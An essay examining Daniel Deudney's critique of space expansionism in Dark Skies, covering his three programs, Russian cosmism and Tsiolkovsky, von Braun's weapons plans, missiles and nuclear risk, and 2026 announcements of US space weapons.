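# Daniel Deudney's History of the Idea of Expanding into Space

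## Deudney's book and the three programs he finds in space thinking

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney examines the belief that humans can and should expand into space, and argues that acting on it would endanger humanity. Deudney teaches international relations and political theory at Johns Hopkins University. He previously worked on energy and environment in the US Senate and at the Worldwatch Institute, a research group in Washington. His best-known book, *Bounding Power* (2007), is about how states might escape anarchy without falling into despotism.

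Deudney holds that the main effect of the Space Age so far has been to make nuclear war more likely. He counts ballistic missiles as space weapons because they cross space on the way to their targets, so he regards the missile program as the largest space program to date, though few people recognise it as one. He expects that a "solar archipelago" of many separate human colonies across the solar system would bring wars between worlds, harsh government and perhaps the end of the human species. New Books Network sums up his advice as "fully relinquish the quest", but Deudney himself is more guarded. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, quotes his judgement that ambitious expansion is undesirable "for at least several centuries". The planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022), in a review of *Dark Skies*, notes that Deudney grants that humanity must leave the Earth in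 the very long term to survive.

### Space expansionism as an ideology

"Space expansionism" is Deudney's own term. In an interview in Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, he defined it as a roughly century-old body of thought and advocacy which holds that humans can and should go into space and will benefit greatly from what they do there. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) had already said that some advocates think the expansion is inevitable as well as desirable. He said their case is as much about the Earth as about space, because it draws on the claim that the planet has dire problems which large projects in space could solve.

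Deudney calls space expansionism a "complex and captivating ideology", a phrase Roy (2020) quotes in *Dark Skies*. Mattera (2022), in *La menace de l'espace*, explains more fully why the word "ideology" fits. Space advocates offer a diagnosis (the Earth is finite, and growth on it must hit limits) and a cure, and they present the current moment as the turning point in a story that runs from the human past to the stars. They have little patience with doubters. They also make assumptions about politics and society that neither historians nor social scientists have examined, and Deudney calls this exemption from ordinary scrutiny space exceptionalism. Roy, a retired engineer who has long worked on ideas for terraforming, reads him as going further and treating space expansionism as a religion with a scientific basis. People can hold a belief ideologically and still be right, so the label doesn't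 show whether a Mars colony is a good idea. It does mean that promises of freedom, peace and survival in space are political claims and can be questioned like any others.

Deudney told Literary Hub that space expansionism is "one module" of a much older and wider activity, which he calls technological futurism. It consists of forecasting what technologies might exist and assessing what they would do. He traces it to *New Atlantis*, a work of fiction by the seventeenth-century English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon, who believed that his program for acquiring knowledge would transform the human condition. Existing inventions had plainly mattered a great deal, so it made sense to imagine future ones. By the end of the nineteenth century, the results of science were everywhere, and H. G. Wells was making such forecasts with more sophistication. Armies, corporations and government agencies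 later made the practice routine.

Wells matters to Deudney for more than his science fiction. Deudney says earlier writers who explained politics by material conditions mostly focused on geography, whereas Wells focused on technology and treated invention as a general process rather than one machine at a time. He thinks Wells missed the vitality of capitalism and the damage industry would do to the environment. Wells also concluded that growing interdependence called for a world government, though not one built like an enlarged nation-state, and Deudney's own theory develops that idea. Deudney therefore belongs to the tradition he describes. *Dark Skies* is itself a long forecast, and in it he argues that space expansionists forecast badly, with mistaken geography, poor historical analogies and a slanted view of geopolitics.

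### The three programs and their place in the book

The history of these ideas is mainly in the third of the book's four parts. According to a review in The New Atlantis, Part One introduces the schools of space advocacy, Part Two covers the harshness of the space environment and the technologies settlers would need, and Part Three has a chapter on each of three programs. Deudney waits until Part Four to set out his theory of geopolitics, which concerns how geography and technology together do and do not determine human choices, and to derive his formal verdicts from it.

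Deudney names military space expansionism after Wernher von Braun, the engineer who built rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the United States. Its goal is to dominate the Earth by using space for weapons. Governments have mostly followed this program, and Deudney blames it for the greatest harm so far, making nuclear war more likely. Crawford finds this part of the book uncontroversial, though other readers object to counting missiles as space weapons.

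Habitat space expansionism, which Deudney names for the Russian rocketry pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, includes building orbiting habitats and planetary colonies, mining asteroids, engineering whole planets (including Earth), and altering human beings, by evolution or design, to suit life elsewhere. Crawford reports Deudney's conclusion that some of these activities are as dangerous as the military program, and perhaps more dangerous in the long run. Williston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review in 2020, quotes the harsher judgment that the habitat program is, for humanity, "an expensive suicide cult". This judgment rests on a premise that many of the program's supporters accept, that people who settle other worlds will diverge into new species. Supporters assume that these successors will be better than we are. Deudney calls this the ascensionist assumption and says that nobody has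 examined it.

Planetary security space expansionism is named after the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the American astronomer Carl Sagan. In this program, activity in space serves the Earth. Satellites monitor whether states keep their arms-control and environmental agreements, scientific exploration continues, and spacefaring states work together against asteroids. Deudney also includes what he calls Whole Earth Identity, the hope that easier communication and pictures of the Earth from space will lead people to see themselves as one community. His own position is very close to this program.

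Deudney sorts ideas in order to judge them. He groups Clarke with Sagan because they wanted similar things from space, and he does not need to show that either learned from the other. A historian tracing how Tsiolkovsky's readers became rocket engineers would need letters, society minutes and budgets. Bowen, a specialist in space warfare at the University of Leicester, recommends *Dark Skies* on the same reading list as the space historians Walter McDougall and Asif Siddiqi, although Deudney's book has a different purpose from theirs. Deudney also makes judgements in the descriptive chapters. The reviewer in The New Atlantis found it confusing that the theory arrives so late, when Deudney "has been assessing space expansionism all along".

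This arrangement could easily produce caricature, but even Bayesian Investor, a blogger who counts himself among Deudney's adversaries, judges in his review *Dark Skies* (2023) that 95 percent of the book consists of uncontroversial claims that accurately describe the views under attack. He objects to the occasional insult and, above all, to Deudney's forecasts.

### Existential risk and Cautious Soterianism

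Deudney bases his verdicts on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. A disaster from which humanity eventually recovers does not count, however many people it kills. Advocates of space settlement have long used this standard to argue for colonies on Mars or among the asteroids, which they say would survive a nuclear war or an impact that ended human life on Earth. Deudney accepts the standard but concludes that space expansion is itself an existential risk.

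Deudney's tenth chapter names six dangers that space settlement would create or worsen. He grades them by severity, as Al Globus of the National Space Society shows in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, although Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* calls all six existential. Deudney rates weaker treaties and pressure towards a totalitarian world government as serious, and wars between worlds and deliberate asteroid strikes as catastrophic. He reserves "existential" for the rise of new species descended from humans and for dangers nobody can foresee. The gravest charges are therefore the most speculative, and Globus replies that people could have raised the same alarm about unknown dangers when they first made flint arrowheads.

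Globus's better objection is that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. The dangers of settlement count against it only if staying on Earth is safer, and a humanity confined to Earth would still face supervolcanoes, pandemics and its own nuclear arsenals. Crawford doesn't oppose settlement, but he gives Deudney some support here. He thinks that as long as anarchy prevails between worlds, a malign actor is almost certainly more likely to aim a large asteroid at the Earth in the next few centuries than a civilisation-destroying asteroid is to hit it naturally.

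Deudney wants to slow and steer dangerous technologies, chiefly by regulating them, and to give up a few altogether. He calls this last step relinquishment, which he defines, in a line Crawford quotes, as "completely forgoing a technology or activity". His position is Cautious Soterianism, named after Soteria, the Greek goddess of safety. According to Williston, Deudney places it between Luddite Technophobia and Promethean Technophilia, which is named after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Deudney does not accept feasibility as an argument for a technology. In 2016 he likened cheaper access to space to cheaper enrichment of uranium, an advance that only brings something undesirable closer.

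Whether this is a middle position depends on the technology. Deudney accepts weather satellites and robotic probes, but he comes close to wanting settlement prohibited, at least for the next few centuries. Milligan observes that Deudney's argument relies far more on relinquishing than on regulating. The reviewer in The New Atlantis finds each of Deudney's arguments strong on its own, but thinks that together they lead to such aversion to risk that nearly any action, or failure to act, becomes unacceptable.

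### How well the sorting holds

Crawford doubts that the views and legacies of such different people "can be so easily pigeon-holed". He does not argue the point at length, but Sagan is an obvious example. Williston quotes Sagan's formula for other worlds, "Visit yes, settle not yet," which suggests that Sagan disagreed with the habitat program about timing as much as about the goal. Deudney, who proposes a pause of several centuries, does something similar. Bowen names Sagan alongside Tsiolkovsky as a source of space expansionist ideals that have gone unchallenged for too long.

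Part of the trouble is that the main term is unclear. If planetary security is a strand of space expansionism, then Deudney, who supports it, is a space expansionist, yet in interviews he generally keeps the word for people he disagrees with. In a review of *Dark Skies* for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, Major Matthew Sanchez makes a related complaint that Deudney never concretely defines the group. Sanchez wonders whether his own association with the US Space Force makes him a military space expansionist, and whether his father, who sometimes photographs the moon, is one too.

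Deudney's definition excludes the father, who has made no claim about where humanity ought to go. It covers beliefs rather than jobs, so whether it includes the son depends on what he thinks space is for. But Sanchez is right that the definition lacks a rule for who belongs to this body of thought, which makes it hard to check Deudney's claim that it has dominated expectations of the human future in space. Its members also disagree about a good deal. By Deudney's account, most space expansionists see world government as a problem and colonies as an escape from it, while a few would postpone large ventures until something like a world government exists, so that states do not carry their rivalries into space.

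Other readers divide space thinking differently. Williston presents two paradigms, merging von Braun with Tsiolkovsky and setting both against Clarke and Sagan. Perkovich (2022) also describes two groups, "space expansionists" and "Earth improvers", and the improvers want equipment in orbit to watch for environmental and military threats. Joining von Braun with Tsiolkovsky makes some sense, because Deudney condemns both programs and would-be settlers depend on rockets whose development owed much to the military. But it hides a difference of purpose. A general who wants to command Earth orbit doesn't need cities on Mars, and a libertarian may want those cities in order to escape military power. The goal of Williston's merged paradigm is total interplanetary hegemony, which few of the people who have wanted to live in space have sought.

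Milligan's objection is more fundamental, because it applies however many programs one counts. He distinguishes writers who treat space as a normal domain, where familiar ethical and political problems recur in new conditions, from those who treat it as a special one that leads to utopia or ruin. This puts Deudney in the same group as the optimists he criticises, since both treat space as special. Milligan prefers the normal view and doubts that anyone can know where such a complex process is heading, though he calls *Dark Skies* by far the most rigorous statement of the pessimistic case.

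The scheme classifies purposes better than it classifies people, because one person can support two programs at once or move from one to another over a career. The labels are still useful for describing such mixtures, and for describing technologies that serve more than one purpose. Equipment that could shift an asteroid's orbit would be used for mining in the habitat program, for defence in the planetary security program and as a weapon in the military program. Globus argues that asteroids would make poor weapons, inferior in almost every way to nuclear bombs. He may be right, but his argument concerns only the military use and does not settle whether anyone should build the equipment for the other two.

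## Tsiolkovsky and Russian cosmism, 1870s to 1930s

Deudney named the habitat program after Tsiolkovsky, but a Moscow librarian, Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), had already argued that people must leave the Earth. Later writers put both men in one tradition, Russian cosmism, and often describe Fedorov as Tsiolkovsky's teacher. But the two men wanted different things from space. Fedorov hoped to resurrect everyone who had ever died, while Tsiolkovsky expected humans to give way to something better, and Deudney attacks the second of these hopes.

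### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov published nothing in his lifetime. Three years after his death, two disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of *The Philosophy of the Common Task* and gave them away to interested intellectuals. The historian Asif Siddiqi sets out its doctrine in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of "Russian Cosmism"* (2016). Fedorov saw Christianity as above all a religion of resurrection and concluded that humanity should imitate Christ literally, by using science to raise the dead. Death scatters a body's particles, so people would have to gather and reassemble them. Once they had done this for every past generation, there would be no more births or deaths. Fedorov thought that people could not cure any of society's ills while death remained.

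Fedorov's plan required space travel for practical reasons. He believed that the particles of the dead lie scattered through the universe, so the living must travel to the Moon, the planets and the stars to recover them. The resurrected would also need somewhere to live. He appealed to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population outruns the food supply, and held that anyone who refuses to go into space leaves Malthus's problem unsolved. Before emigrating, he thought, humanity should learn to control the weather and to steer the Earth itself like a ship. Fedorov called nature the enemy and required every person, living or dead, to join the campaign against it, which is why Siddiqi thinks the common task can be read as totalitarian.

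Tolstoy and Dostoyevsky knew and admired at least the religious side of these ideas. Few other people had heard of them.

### Tsiolkovsky's rockets and his living atoms

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a self-educated provincial schoolteacher whose first passion was designing a passenger airship. He wrote science fiction about space travel, and in 1903 he published a mathematical study of how liquid-fuelled rockets could make it possible, with supplements over the next eleven years. Siddiqi calls the series the first fully coherent mathematical treatment, anywhere in the world, of what had been a matter of speculation and myth. Engineers still use its central result, the rocket equation:

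Δv = u × ln(M₀ / M₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, M₀ is its mass at the start and M₁ is its mass once the fuel has gone. The logarithm makes spaceflight hard because a rocket must start out 7.4 times as heavy as it ends to reach twice its exhaust speed, and 20 times as heavy to reach three times its exhaust speed. A faster exhaust therefore helps much more than extra fuel, and liquid fuels give a faster exhaust than gunpowder.

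Tsiolkovsky gave his reasons for going into space in booklets that he printed himself in Kaluga, beginning with *Nirvana* in 1914. He published 68 philosophical works and left many others unpublished, and together they are far longer than his technical writing. The most complete statement of his philosophy is *Monism of the Universe* (1925). He held that all matter consists of a single substance and obeys a single set of laws, and that its smallest parts, "atoms of ether" much finer than ordinary atoms, are alive and indestructible. He believed that when a person dies, these atoms disperse and eventually enter other bodies. In between they have no memory or sense of time, so they do not experience the wait, however long, and their separate lives join into one continuous and happy life. He therefore considered death an illusion. Little of this was original. Tsiolkovsky took much from the German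 thinkers Gustav Fechner and Ernst Haeckel, and some from theosophy, Helena Blavatsky's occult movement.

His eugenics grew out of this physics. If an atom may one day live in any kind of creature, its future happiness depends on no creature being wretched. Tsiolkovsky therefore called for the extermination of imperfect plants and animals and for a "battle" against the procreation of people he considered defective. In an essay he finished in 1918, he wrote that he did not wish to live the life of the races he ranked lowest. He concluded that the good of every atom, including the atoms in those people's own bodies, required the extinction of those races. Siddiqi links these views to the racist and eugenic ideas then fashionable in Western Europe and America. But Tsiolkovsky also made them part of his plan for the species, so a modern admirer cannot easily discard them and keep the rest.

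### Escape and perfection

The philosophy contains an apocalyptic promise and a utopian one. The apocalyptic promise is that humanity will survive by leaving Earth. It has to leave because the planet will become overcrowded, geological or cosmic disasters may strike, and the Sun will eventually go out.

Tsiolkovsky's utopian promise is a better kind of existence. Leaders he called "presidents" would introduce new ways of living, and people who had mastered nature and moved into space would get on perfectly with one another. They would evolve into an immortal species, *Homo cosmicus*, that lived on sunlight in open space, and eventually into a form of radiation.

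Tsiolkovsky expected sunlight to be the main resource in either case. In 1929 he wrote that conquering the solar system would yield two billion times as much energy and life as the Earth has. The energy figure is about right, because the Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light. He also saw the asteroids as a source of minerals and considered how to manage and pay for industry there.

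Tsiolkovsky's promises of survival and utopia do not fit together well. People who fear the death of the Sun want humans to outlive it, but his utopia ends with no humans left. He saw no difficulty because he believed that what survives is the living atom, which was never specifically human. Anyone who doubts that atoms are alive has to choose between human survival and his utopia.

### What Tsiolkovsky owed to Fedorov

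Popular accounts begin the story with Fedorov. The Theosophical Society's *Navigating Spaceship Earth* presents him as the thinker whose ideas all the later cosmists built on or sometimes reacted against. George Carey, who made a BBC documentary on the subject in 2011, credited Fedorov with setting Russia on course for Yuri Gagarin's flight.

The main evidence for Fedorov's influence on Tsiolkovsky is a supposed meeting. Tsiolkovsky lived in Moscow as a teenager from 1873 to 1876 and used a library where Fedorov worked. In his autobiography, published posthumously in 1939, he recalls that he "met" Fedorov there. Siddiqi checked the pencil manuscript and found that Tsiolkovsky had written only that he "noticed" Fedorov, and had strongly implied that they never spoke. The story that Fedorov steered him towards space travel probably began with a newspaper article in 1971. Tsiolkovsky himself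 credited the novelist Jules Verne, writing in the 1911 instalment of his rocket study that Verne had sown the first seeds of the idea.

"Russian cosmism" is also a late label. Neither man used it, and it probably first appeared in print in a Soviet philosophical encyclopedia in 1970. Later that decade, scholars led by Svetlana Semenova used it to give Fedorov a central place in Russian philosophy. By the 1990s it named a movement with ties to both Russian nationalism and transhumanism, which seeks to take humans beyond their present form. Siddiqi calls cosmism an invented tradition. Its promoters found similar ideas in scattered authors and took the similarity as proof that a movement had existed.

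The Soviet Union had a craze for space in the 1920s. According to Palladium's *A New Cosmist Moment*, admirers of Tsiolkovsky founded a society for interplanetary travel in 1924, and Soviet publishers brought out more than two dozen monographs on spaceflight between 1923 and 1932, compared with two in the United States. Siddiqi names the popular science writers Yakov Perelman and Nikolai Rynin and the engineer Fridrikh Tsander among the leading activists, and finds no evidence that any leading activist drew on Fedorov. Fedorov had a small circle of followers. A group of anarchist artists, the Biocosmists, also demanded immortality and the freedom to move about the cosmos, and when Lenin died they announced a program to resurrect him. The group soon broke up and had little influence.

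Tsiolkovsky's own philosophy fared hardly better. Siddiqi knows of no published comment on it in the Soviet media of the 1920s and 1930s. Sergei Korolev, the designer behind Sputnik, and Valentin Glushko, who built the engines that carried Gagarin, revered Tsiolkovsky as a genius of rocketry but gave no sign of having read his philosophical writing about blissful atoms. Siddiqi gives good reason to doubt that such silence was merely prudence under Stalin. Participants in the space program published hundreds of memoirs in the 1990s, many of them fiercely critical of the Soviet state, and none suggests that mysticism inspired its author.

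He allows for a weaker connection. Tsiolkovsky more than likely knew of *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, but a journalist who had talked with him reported that he heard of Fedorov's ideas about ten years after the book was published, which would be long after the 1903 paper. Fedorov may therefore have influenced Tsiolkovsky's philosophy, but is very unlikely to have inspired his work on rockets.

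Little of this affects Deudney's argument. Neither his Literary Hub interview nor the reviews of *Dark Skies* by Williston, in Boston Review, and in The New Atlantis mention Fedorov or cosmism, and the criticisms they report do not depend on Fedorov. Siddiqi's finding that the Soviet rocket industry ignored Tsiolkovsky's philosophy even fits Deudney's argument, since it is what one would expect if governments have mostly pursued the military program.

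The findings count against the idea that the habitat program was already a widely held creed between the wars. Tsiolkovsky's Soviet readers admired his mathematics but mostly ignored the purpose he gave for it. Semenova's example also shows how easily people can mistake a list of like-minded authors for a lineage, and a reader of Deudney's history could make the same mistake with his three programs.

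### The cradle and the dying Sun

Tsiolkovsky's most famous sentence is "Earth is the cradle of humanity, but one cannot live in a cradle forever." The space historian Walter McDougall, in an endorsement of *Dark Skies*, dates it to 1911 and quotes Deudney's retort that if humans are infants, most of their visions of the future are probably "infantile as well". That retort would apply to Deudney's forecasts too. A better objection is that a child leaves the cradle for a house that other people have made habitable, and nobody has made Mars habitable.

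The saying often accompanies the argument from the death of the Sun. Deudney accepts that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, but replies that humanity has a few hundred million years to prepare, so the event is irrelevant to any choice in the coming decades or centuries. Williston compares the expansionists to someone who learns that they must leave the family home in several years and starts packing at once. The arithmetic supports Deudney's reply, since a pause of 500 years is less than two millionths of 300 million years. A person who cared only about outliving the Sun would lose almost nothing by waiting, provided that humanity could still leave when the pause ended. The reply does not address Tsiolkovsky's other reasons for leaving, overpopulation and natural disasters, which could arrive much sooner.

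In *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), written for readers interested in humanity's long-term future, Cody Fenwick complains that Deudney never deals with the extinction that awaits a species that stays on Earth forever. Fenwick guesses at several explanations, including that Deudney thinks leaving will become sensible when the Earth nears the end of its habitable life. That guess fits Crawford's report that Deudney accepts an eventual departure.

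The reviewer in The New Atlantis agrees about the Sun but raises a harder problem, which is how far ahead Deudney himself can justifiably look. English colonists in America took some 150 years to rebel. Settling Mars would be so much harder that a conflict with Earth might take two or three times as long to develop, and Deudney gives no timetable. The reviewer wonders whether policy should look ahead 1,000 years, 250, or ten. If the danger from the Sun is too far off to count, dangers that would take many centuries to appear should also count for less. A defender of Deudney could answer that what matters is when a choice becomes hard to undo. Founding an independent colony might commit later generations to living with whatever it became, whereas nobody needs to do anything about the Sun for a very long time.

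### Evolution and the successors of humanity

Advocates of space settlement have often presented it as the next step in evolution, like life's move from sea to land. Deudney finds that most habitat expansionists hold some version of this story, in which the whole history of life leads up to leaving Earth. He then uses evolutionary theory to argue against them.

He begins with isolation. Populations that live apart in different conditions diverge, as the animals of the Galápagos Islands did. Separate worlds would be much further apart than islands and much stranger, and settlers would have to alter their bodies and technology to live there at all. Williston says the likely outcome, some centuries after a viable Mars colony, is many intelligent species.

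The expansionists rely on the ascensionist assumption that the newcomers will be better than we are. Evolution does not support this. Natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings, and in three and a half billion years it has not made species noticeably more tolerant of one another. Related species compete for space and resources. Williston cites our own species, which interbred with the Neanderthals for a while and then exterminated them. Deudney speaks of a suicide cult because, although expansion may well help life to survive, its supporters recommend a series of steps that ends with humanity's disappearance. The philosopher Émile Torres, who drew on the book before it came out, similarly argued in an essay excerpted as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018) that colonising the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

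The attack on the ascensionist assumption succeeds, but it does not show that the successors would be worse than us, since natural selection has produced cooperation as well as predation. To show that different descendants would be dangerous, Deudney needs a political claim, namely that separate worlds with no government above them would arm against each other. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) also reads Deudney's main objections as geopolitical. Crawford treats extinction caused by post-human colonists as a distant possibility and argues that strong enough institutions could keep the risks low.

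The word "suicide" also covers two different outcomes. In one, the successors kill the remaining humans. In the other, humans gradually turn into the successors, and the change kills nobody. And if a new species arose on Mars while people went on living on Earth, humanity would have gained a related species without losing anything. Fenwick considers this one of the weakest parts of the book, because Deudney equates changing into another species with extinction and barely considers that very different descendants could have lives well worth living. Fenwick's objection, which applies only if the change is peaceful, will persuade readers who care how well future beings live, whatever they are, but not those who value *Homo sapiens* as such.

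The program bears Tsiolkovsky's name, but he is an awkward example of the ascensionist assumption because he at least asked why humanity's successors would be better. He answered that people would decide who was allowed to breed and who was to die out. He would also have accepted without embarrassment that humanity was to end. The criticism largely does not apply to Fedorov, whose common task was to restore the dead. He allowed that their new bodies might not look human, but he did not want to replace humanity with a perfected species.

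In *The nutshell kings*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2022) rejects this style of forecasting. He criticises Torres and other sceptics rather than Deudney, and thinks it arrogant to lecture people centuries or millennia from now on the basis of today's politics. He compares the sceptics to someone urging our early ancestors never to leave their corner of East Africa. But if we can't predict what our remote descendants will be like, Tsiolkovsky had no grounds for promising that they would be perfect. The African comparison is also less comforting than Ćirković intends, because several human species arose as early humans spread across the continents, and only ours is left.

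### Artificial intelligence

In Deudney's argument, AI is both a possible successor and a danger. Williston lists artificial intelligences and cyborgs among the beings that would spread between the planets, and adds that most enthusiasts for artificial superintelligence make some version of the ascensionist assumption. Bayesian Investor observes that AI, nanotechnology and genetic modification make up much of what the book condemns as "Promethean".

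According to Fenwick, Deudney believes that settling space would make AI more of an existential risk, because Earth could not stop distant colonies from building unfriendly AI, whose goals conflict with human welfare. This reverses a familiar argument for leaving Earth. New Books Network's description of the book lists runaway artificial superintelligence among the catastrophes that make space look like a refuge, but on Deudney's account, colonists could build it there too. Globus's demand for a comparison with a future without settlements also applies here. If people on Earth build such a system before any colony can support itself, the colonies will have added nothing to the danger.

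Fenwick complains that Deudney mentions AI but does not discuss how advanced AI would change the course of settlement or how soon it might arrive. Fenwick thinks readers who expect it within a few decades may find the whole argument less relevant. The book also has little on digital people, minds that would run as software, although many of those who expect humanity's descendants to settle the galaxy think those descendants will be digital. Digital people would need no air or gravity. Exact copies on different worlds need not drift apart as isolated animals do, but they could also choose to redesign themselves much faster than any animal evolves.

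Fenwick suspects the same gap explains why Deudney does not take "astronomical waste" seriously. This is the argument that humanity gives up an immense number of good lives if it never settles space. Tsiolkovsky made a version of it in 1929, when he promised two billion times the energy and life of the Earth.

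## Von Braun, Clarke and Sagan: weapons and the protection of the Earth, 1940s to 1990s

Tsiolkovsky had worked out on paper how a rocket could reach space, and the German army funded the first one that came close. On 3 October 1942, Wernher von Braun's team sent a prototype of the V-2 to a height of 56 miles, and his superior, Walter Dornberger, exclaimed that "the spaceship is born". Two years later Germany was firing V-2s at London. Enslaved prisoners in tunnels near Nordhausen assembled more than twenty a day. The history *The Province of All Mankind* gives the rockets' death toll as 2,754, while Astronomy's *Nukes on the Moon* (2022) gives about 5,000 for London and Antwerp.

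Von Braun told the New Yorker that he and his colleagues had felt "genuine regret" when their missile was used to kill people. *The Province of All Mankind* largely accepts this and describes him as ambivalent about the weapon. But he expressed this regret afterwards, to an American audience, and within a few years of reaching the United States he was proposing a much worse weapon.

### The nuclear-armed space station

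After the war von Braun designed missiles for the US Army and tried in his spare time to win support for spaceflight, which most Americans regarded as science fiction. He argued that the government should spend billions of dollars on it to gain military power. The historian Michael Neufeld traced this campaign in a 2006 study titled "Space superiority", after von Braun's slogan. Neufeld writes, in a passage quoted by The Space Review, that the centrepiece of the plan was a manned station that would serve as "reconnaissance platform and orbiting battle station" against the Soviet Union.

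Von Braun presented the station to the public in Collier's magazine in 1952 as a wheel 250 feet across that would spin to imitate gravity. In a 1953 article for the journal Ordnance, partly reprinted in *Dr. Wernher von Braun*, he described how it would be built. Reusable rockets, each carrying 36 tons, would bring up segments of nylon-reinforced plastic, and the crew would join them and inflate the wheel like a tyre.

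Von Braun's station would circle the Earth every two hours at a height of 1,075 miles, passing near both poles. The Earth turns 30 degrees in that time, so each pass would lie two time zones west of the one before, and the crew would see every country within a day. This orbit would let them attack any country by releasing winged nuclear bombs and steering them by radio. Stratigery's *Von Braun's Space Station*, a blog post that draws on Neufeld, adds that von Braun's novel about a Mars expedition takes place after such a station has won a third world war and imposed a world government. H. G. Wells had hoped that world government would come from interdependence, but in the novel it comes from bombing. The industry that built the station then builds the Mars fleet.

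Other scientists soon found faults in the plan. According to Time, the physicist L. H. Thomas objected that destroying such a satellite would be easy and much cheaper than putting it in orbit. In March 1958 President Eisenhower's science advisers called the idea "clumsy and ineffective". They explained that a bomb released from a satellite would keep the satellite's speed of about seven kilometres a second and stay in orbit unless a rocket slowed it down, and that a shot from a moving platform would be far less accurate than one from the ground. Von Braun conceded to Congress that year that a platform in a fixed orbit was a flawed weapon. Eisenhower also turned down the Army's Project Horizon, a possible missile base on the Moon that would have taken 149 launches to build and 64 more to maintain in its first year.

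The Soviet text *U.S. MILITARIST PLANS IN SPACE* cited von Braun's remark that his proposed space station could become an atomic bomber as one of the "dangerous tendencies" in American space policy.

### Missiles and the balance of the Space Age

Governments never built von Braun's station, but they built thousands of long-range missiles, and Deudney's case against the military program rests mainly on these. He calls the intercontinental ballistic missile "the quintessential space weapon", a phrase Williston quotes in Boston Review. The missile's engines burn for a few minutes, and the warhead then coasts in an arc above the atmosphere, where almost no air slows it, before falling on its target. Williston gives its speed as roughly 10,000 miles per hour, which carries it 5,000 miles in half an hour, while a jet bomber flying at 600 miles per hour would need more than eight hours.

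The shorter flight makes war by mistake more likely. A government that detects approaching missiles has minutes to check the report, rather than the hours it would have with bombers. If it launches its own missiles and the alarm proves false, it cannot recall them as it could recall bombers.

Deudney concludes that activity in space has so far done humanity more harm than good. Fenwick notes that this conclusion depends on classing missiles as space technology, because the added threat of nuclear war then outweighs every benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that missiles raised the yearly chance of nuclear war by one in a thousand, and that such a war would kill a billion people. Over sixty years the expected toll would be about 60 million deaths, which storm warnings and better telephone links could hardly offset.

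But if missiles lowered the yearly chance of war by one in a thousand, the same calculation would count in their favour. Many defenders of nuclear deterrence think they did, because no surprise attack could destroy all the missiles hidden in submarines, so neither side gains by striking first. Deudney's argument requires the danger of short warning to outweigh this effect, and nobody can measure either. The reviewer in The New Atlantis sees the record to date as a sign that prudence and ingenuity can manage very dangerous technology. That record is weak evidence, because a world with a one per cent chance of nuclear war each year would still more likely than not go sixty years without one.

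If missiles are left out of the account, Deudney's verdict probably fails. Satellites have aided forecasting, communication, navigation and science, and they let the superpowers watch each other's arsenals. David Burbach of the Naval War College told Astronomy that a wary consensus grew during the Cold War to treat space as a "sanctuary", useful for watching the other side but a poor place to fight. The remaining harms are real but much smaller than the one Deudney attributes to missiles. They include satellites that guide weapons, debris from anti-satellite missile tests, and a Soviet system that could send a nuclear warhead briefly into orbit and bring it in over the South Pole, outside American radar coverage. The Soviet Union tested that system 24 times, unarmed, between 1965 and 1971.

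Missiles cross space, so Deudney can reasonably count them among the things people have done there. Whether the dream of living in space is to blame for them is a separate question. Von Braun came to the German army from a penniless amateur society for space travel, so enthusiasts supplied some of the skill, but armies supplied the money and the purpose and did not need the enthusiasts to be willing. Frank Malina, who developed research rockets at the California Institute of Technology, hated planning to use them for bombardment and asked for leave a week after the bombing of Hiroshima. The US Army carried on without him, and his work led to the Corporal, the first guided missile authorised to carry a nuclear warhead. Missiles are therefore good evidence of what states do with rockets but poor evidence of what settlers would do. Fenwick guesses that Deudney mainly wants to undercut the optimistic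 story people tell about space, and the missiles are enough to do that.

### American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, the US Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, announced that the country "now has on-orbit space control weapons". According to Smith's *Meink* (2026), no public official had said so before. When asked for details, Meink said only that the phrase "was very well thought out".

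The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows such weapons unless they are nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, which states may not put in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. The treaty also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. It does not cover missiles that only pass through space, the weapons that worry Deudney most.

Von Braun wanted his station to strike targets on the ground, whereas the new weapons are for "space control", which the US Space Force defines as contesting space itself. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested on X that they may be jammers, which block a satellite's signals without breaking it up. She told Smith that Russia and China have such jammers and that she assumes the United States does too. But the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) quotes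 General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, as saying that the weapons can defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks", which suggests they could disable satellites that help an enemy fight on the ground. Two days after Meink's announcement, CNN reported that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before a missile attack in March 2026 that wounded 12 American service members in Saudi Arabia.

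Deudney's view that rivalry on Earth spreads into space fits these events well. Samson fears that China and Russia will use the announcement to justify their own weapons, and she notes that the United States depends on satellites more than any other country and has the most to lose. A jammer does not threaten humanity's survival, but there would be a larger danger if one nuclear power blinded another's early-warning satellites and the other country mistook this for the start of a nuclear attack.

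### What Clarke and Sagan wanted

Deudney's alternative is the planetary security program of Clarke and Sagan. Clarke fits it well at first sight. In 1945 he proposed relaying radio signals through satellites that circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same spot. From about 22,000 miles up, one such satellite can cover nearly half the globe, and three can link every region except the areas near the poles. The next year he urged governments to turn the V-2 into a scientific instrument. He also proposed giving the UN Security Council control of all nuclear weapons, which scientists with a "supranational outlook" would guard at remote sites.

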